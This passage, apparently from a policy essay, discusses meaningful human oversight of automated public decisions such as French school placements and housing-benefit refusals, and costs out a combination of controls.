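The Defender of Rights concluded that a school placement decision had been entirely automatic, although the regional director of education was supposed to make it with the help of a committee. In 2021, Affelnet, the French system for allocating school places, rejected every choice of a pupil whose record showed 0.000 for her school assessments. Nobody questioned the figure until her parents asked to see the data.

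Sometimes the workload alone makes real review doubtful. In 2018 one Paris university received 14,777 applications for its law degree, and admissions boards have about a month to rank applicants. Spending ten minutes on each application would have kept about 16 people working full-time for a month.

The Defender recommends binding criteria for what counts as human intervention. These could require an agency to specify when the person intervenes, whether they check the result's accuracy or exercise discretion, and what they consider besides the result. The Defender also cites proposals to set the reviewer's tasks, time and resources in advance and to test whether the review works. In one arrangement, the official does the same task as the algorithm and, if the results differ, decides which to use.

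If nobody can agree on such criteria, the Defender suggests looking at the algorithm's result instead of the reviewer's conduct. Under a test that the legal scholar Liane Huttner proposed, a decision is fully automated if the result is clear, precise and complete enough to serve as the decision by itself. A housing-benefit refusal would count as fully automated even if an official signed it, so the safeguards for automated decisions would still apply. A flag that sends an application to an official would not count.

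An advantage of the test is that nobody has to prove how hard the official thought. But it would cover even refusals that officials had carefully reviewed. In France, it would then bar the authority from using sensitive data, such as data on disability, in those decisions, even though some applicants need the authority to take their disability into account.

Even a careful official cannot repair the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, people correct individual results. In systemic oversight, people study results across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, people enforce legal and contractual duties. At each layer, overseers need to receive the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority, skill and practical means to act on it.

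Suppose a housing official reverses four refusals of seasonal workers in one week. That helps four households, but the system will keep refusing others like them unless the official can alert the team that tests new versions. If the team does nothing, a compliance officer should be able to order it to restore the old version.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, filling in the template showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. These trials tested whether the template was usable, not whether it reduced harm.

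Baum and Laux add that a person whose approval the process requires is part of that process, and may lack the distance to oversee it. Someone other than the official who routinely signs refusals should therefore measure how many of them are wrong.

### A combination for the housing-benefit authority

The proposals leave very different gaps when applied one at a time. The figures below assume 1,000 wrongful refusals a year and, except in the row on appeals, do not account for corrections made on appeal.

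| Control used alone | Officials needed | Wrongful refusals left | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on updates in use | None | 1,000 | Mistakes already in the model, and drift |
| Learning only between approved versions | Less than one | 1,000 | Mistakes that every version makes |
| Appeals | Depends on how many people appeal | 800 | People who do not appeal |
| Review of every refusal, catching 30% | 7 | 700 | Harmful updates |
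| Human decision on every application | 67 | Depends on the officials | Inconsistency between officials, and delay |
| Public approval before adoption | None | 1,000 | Changes after the approval |
| Accurate machine deciding alone | None | 1,000 | Anyone who needs a person to notice a mistake |

A better arrangement combines several of these controls. The authority would first have to justify the learned model in public, including why ordinary software could not apply the benefit's written conditions. If the model passed, it would stay frozen between approved versions, and a named director would be responsible for each version. The model could approve applications by itself where the law allows this, though Finnish law would not, and it could not refuse any. A high score would send the application to an official, who would decide from the household's income, rent and documents without seeing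 the score.

At 30 minutes per file, the yearly work would be roughly as follows:

- 10,000 hours to decide the 20,000 applications with high scores
- 1,000 hours for other officials to decide a random tenth of these again before any refusal goes out
- 500 hours to check 1,000 random approvals
- 290 hours to check some 580 past applications whose result would change under four new versions a year

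The total is 11,790 hours, which would take just under eight officials, about one more than reviewing the refusals alone. Specialists would also have to train and test the model. Checking what each new version changes takes less than 3% of the officials' time, so the workload is a poor reason to allow updates without approval.

If the officials recognise 80% of the eligible households with high scores, they will wrongly refuse 200. The second decisions would correct about 16 of these refusals if the second official is equally good and judges independently, and a fifth of the remaining households would win on appeal. That leaves about 150 households a year without a benefit they are entitled to. If the officials recognise only 30%, about 540 would go without it. The authority employs the same number of people either way, so it needs the second decisions to find out which result it is getting.

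The arrangement has drawbacks for applicants too. Thousands of households would wait for an official while others got their money at once. Families selected by the Dutch childcare model waited months. A short legal deadline would limit the delay, but the authority would need spare staff to meet it.

Other decisions need a different balance of controls. A bank employee has no statute to check a loan applicant against, so a human decision adds less. The bank would have to rely more on testing each version of the system on different groups of borrowers and on explaining refusals well enough for applicants to contest them.

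Border testing during an epidemic is the strongest case for letting a system update itself. Eva received the test results of the travellers it selected within a day or two, the situation changed quickly, and travellers selected by mistake usually only had to isolate briefly. Officials could let such a system adjust its estimates within fixed limits, keep testing some travellers at random, and stop using the system on a set date. They would have less reason to let it update itself if selection led to detention or refusal of entry.
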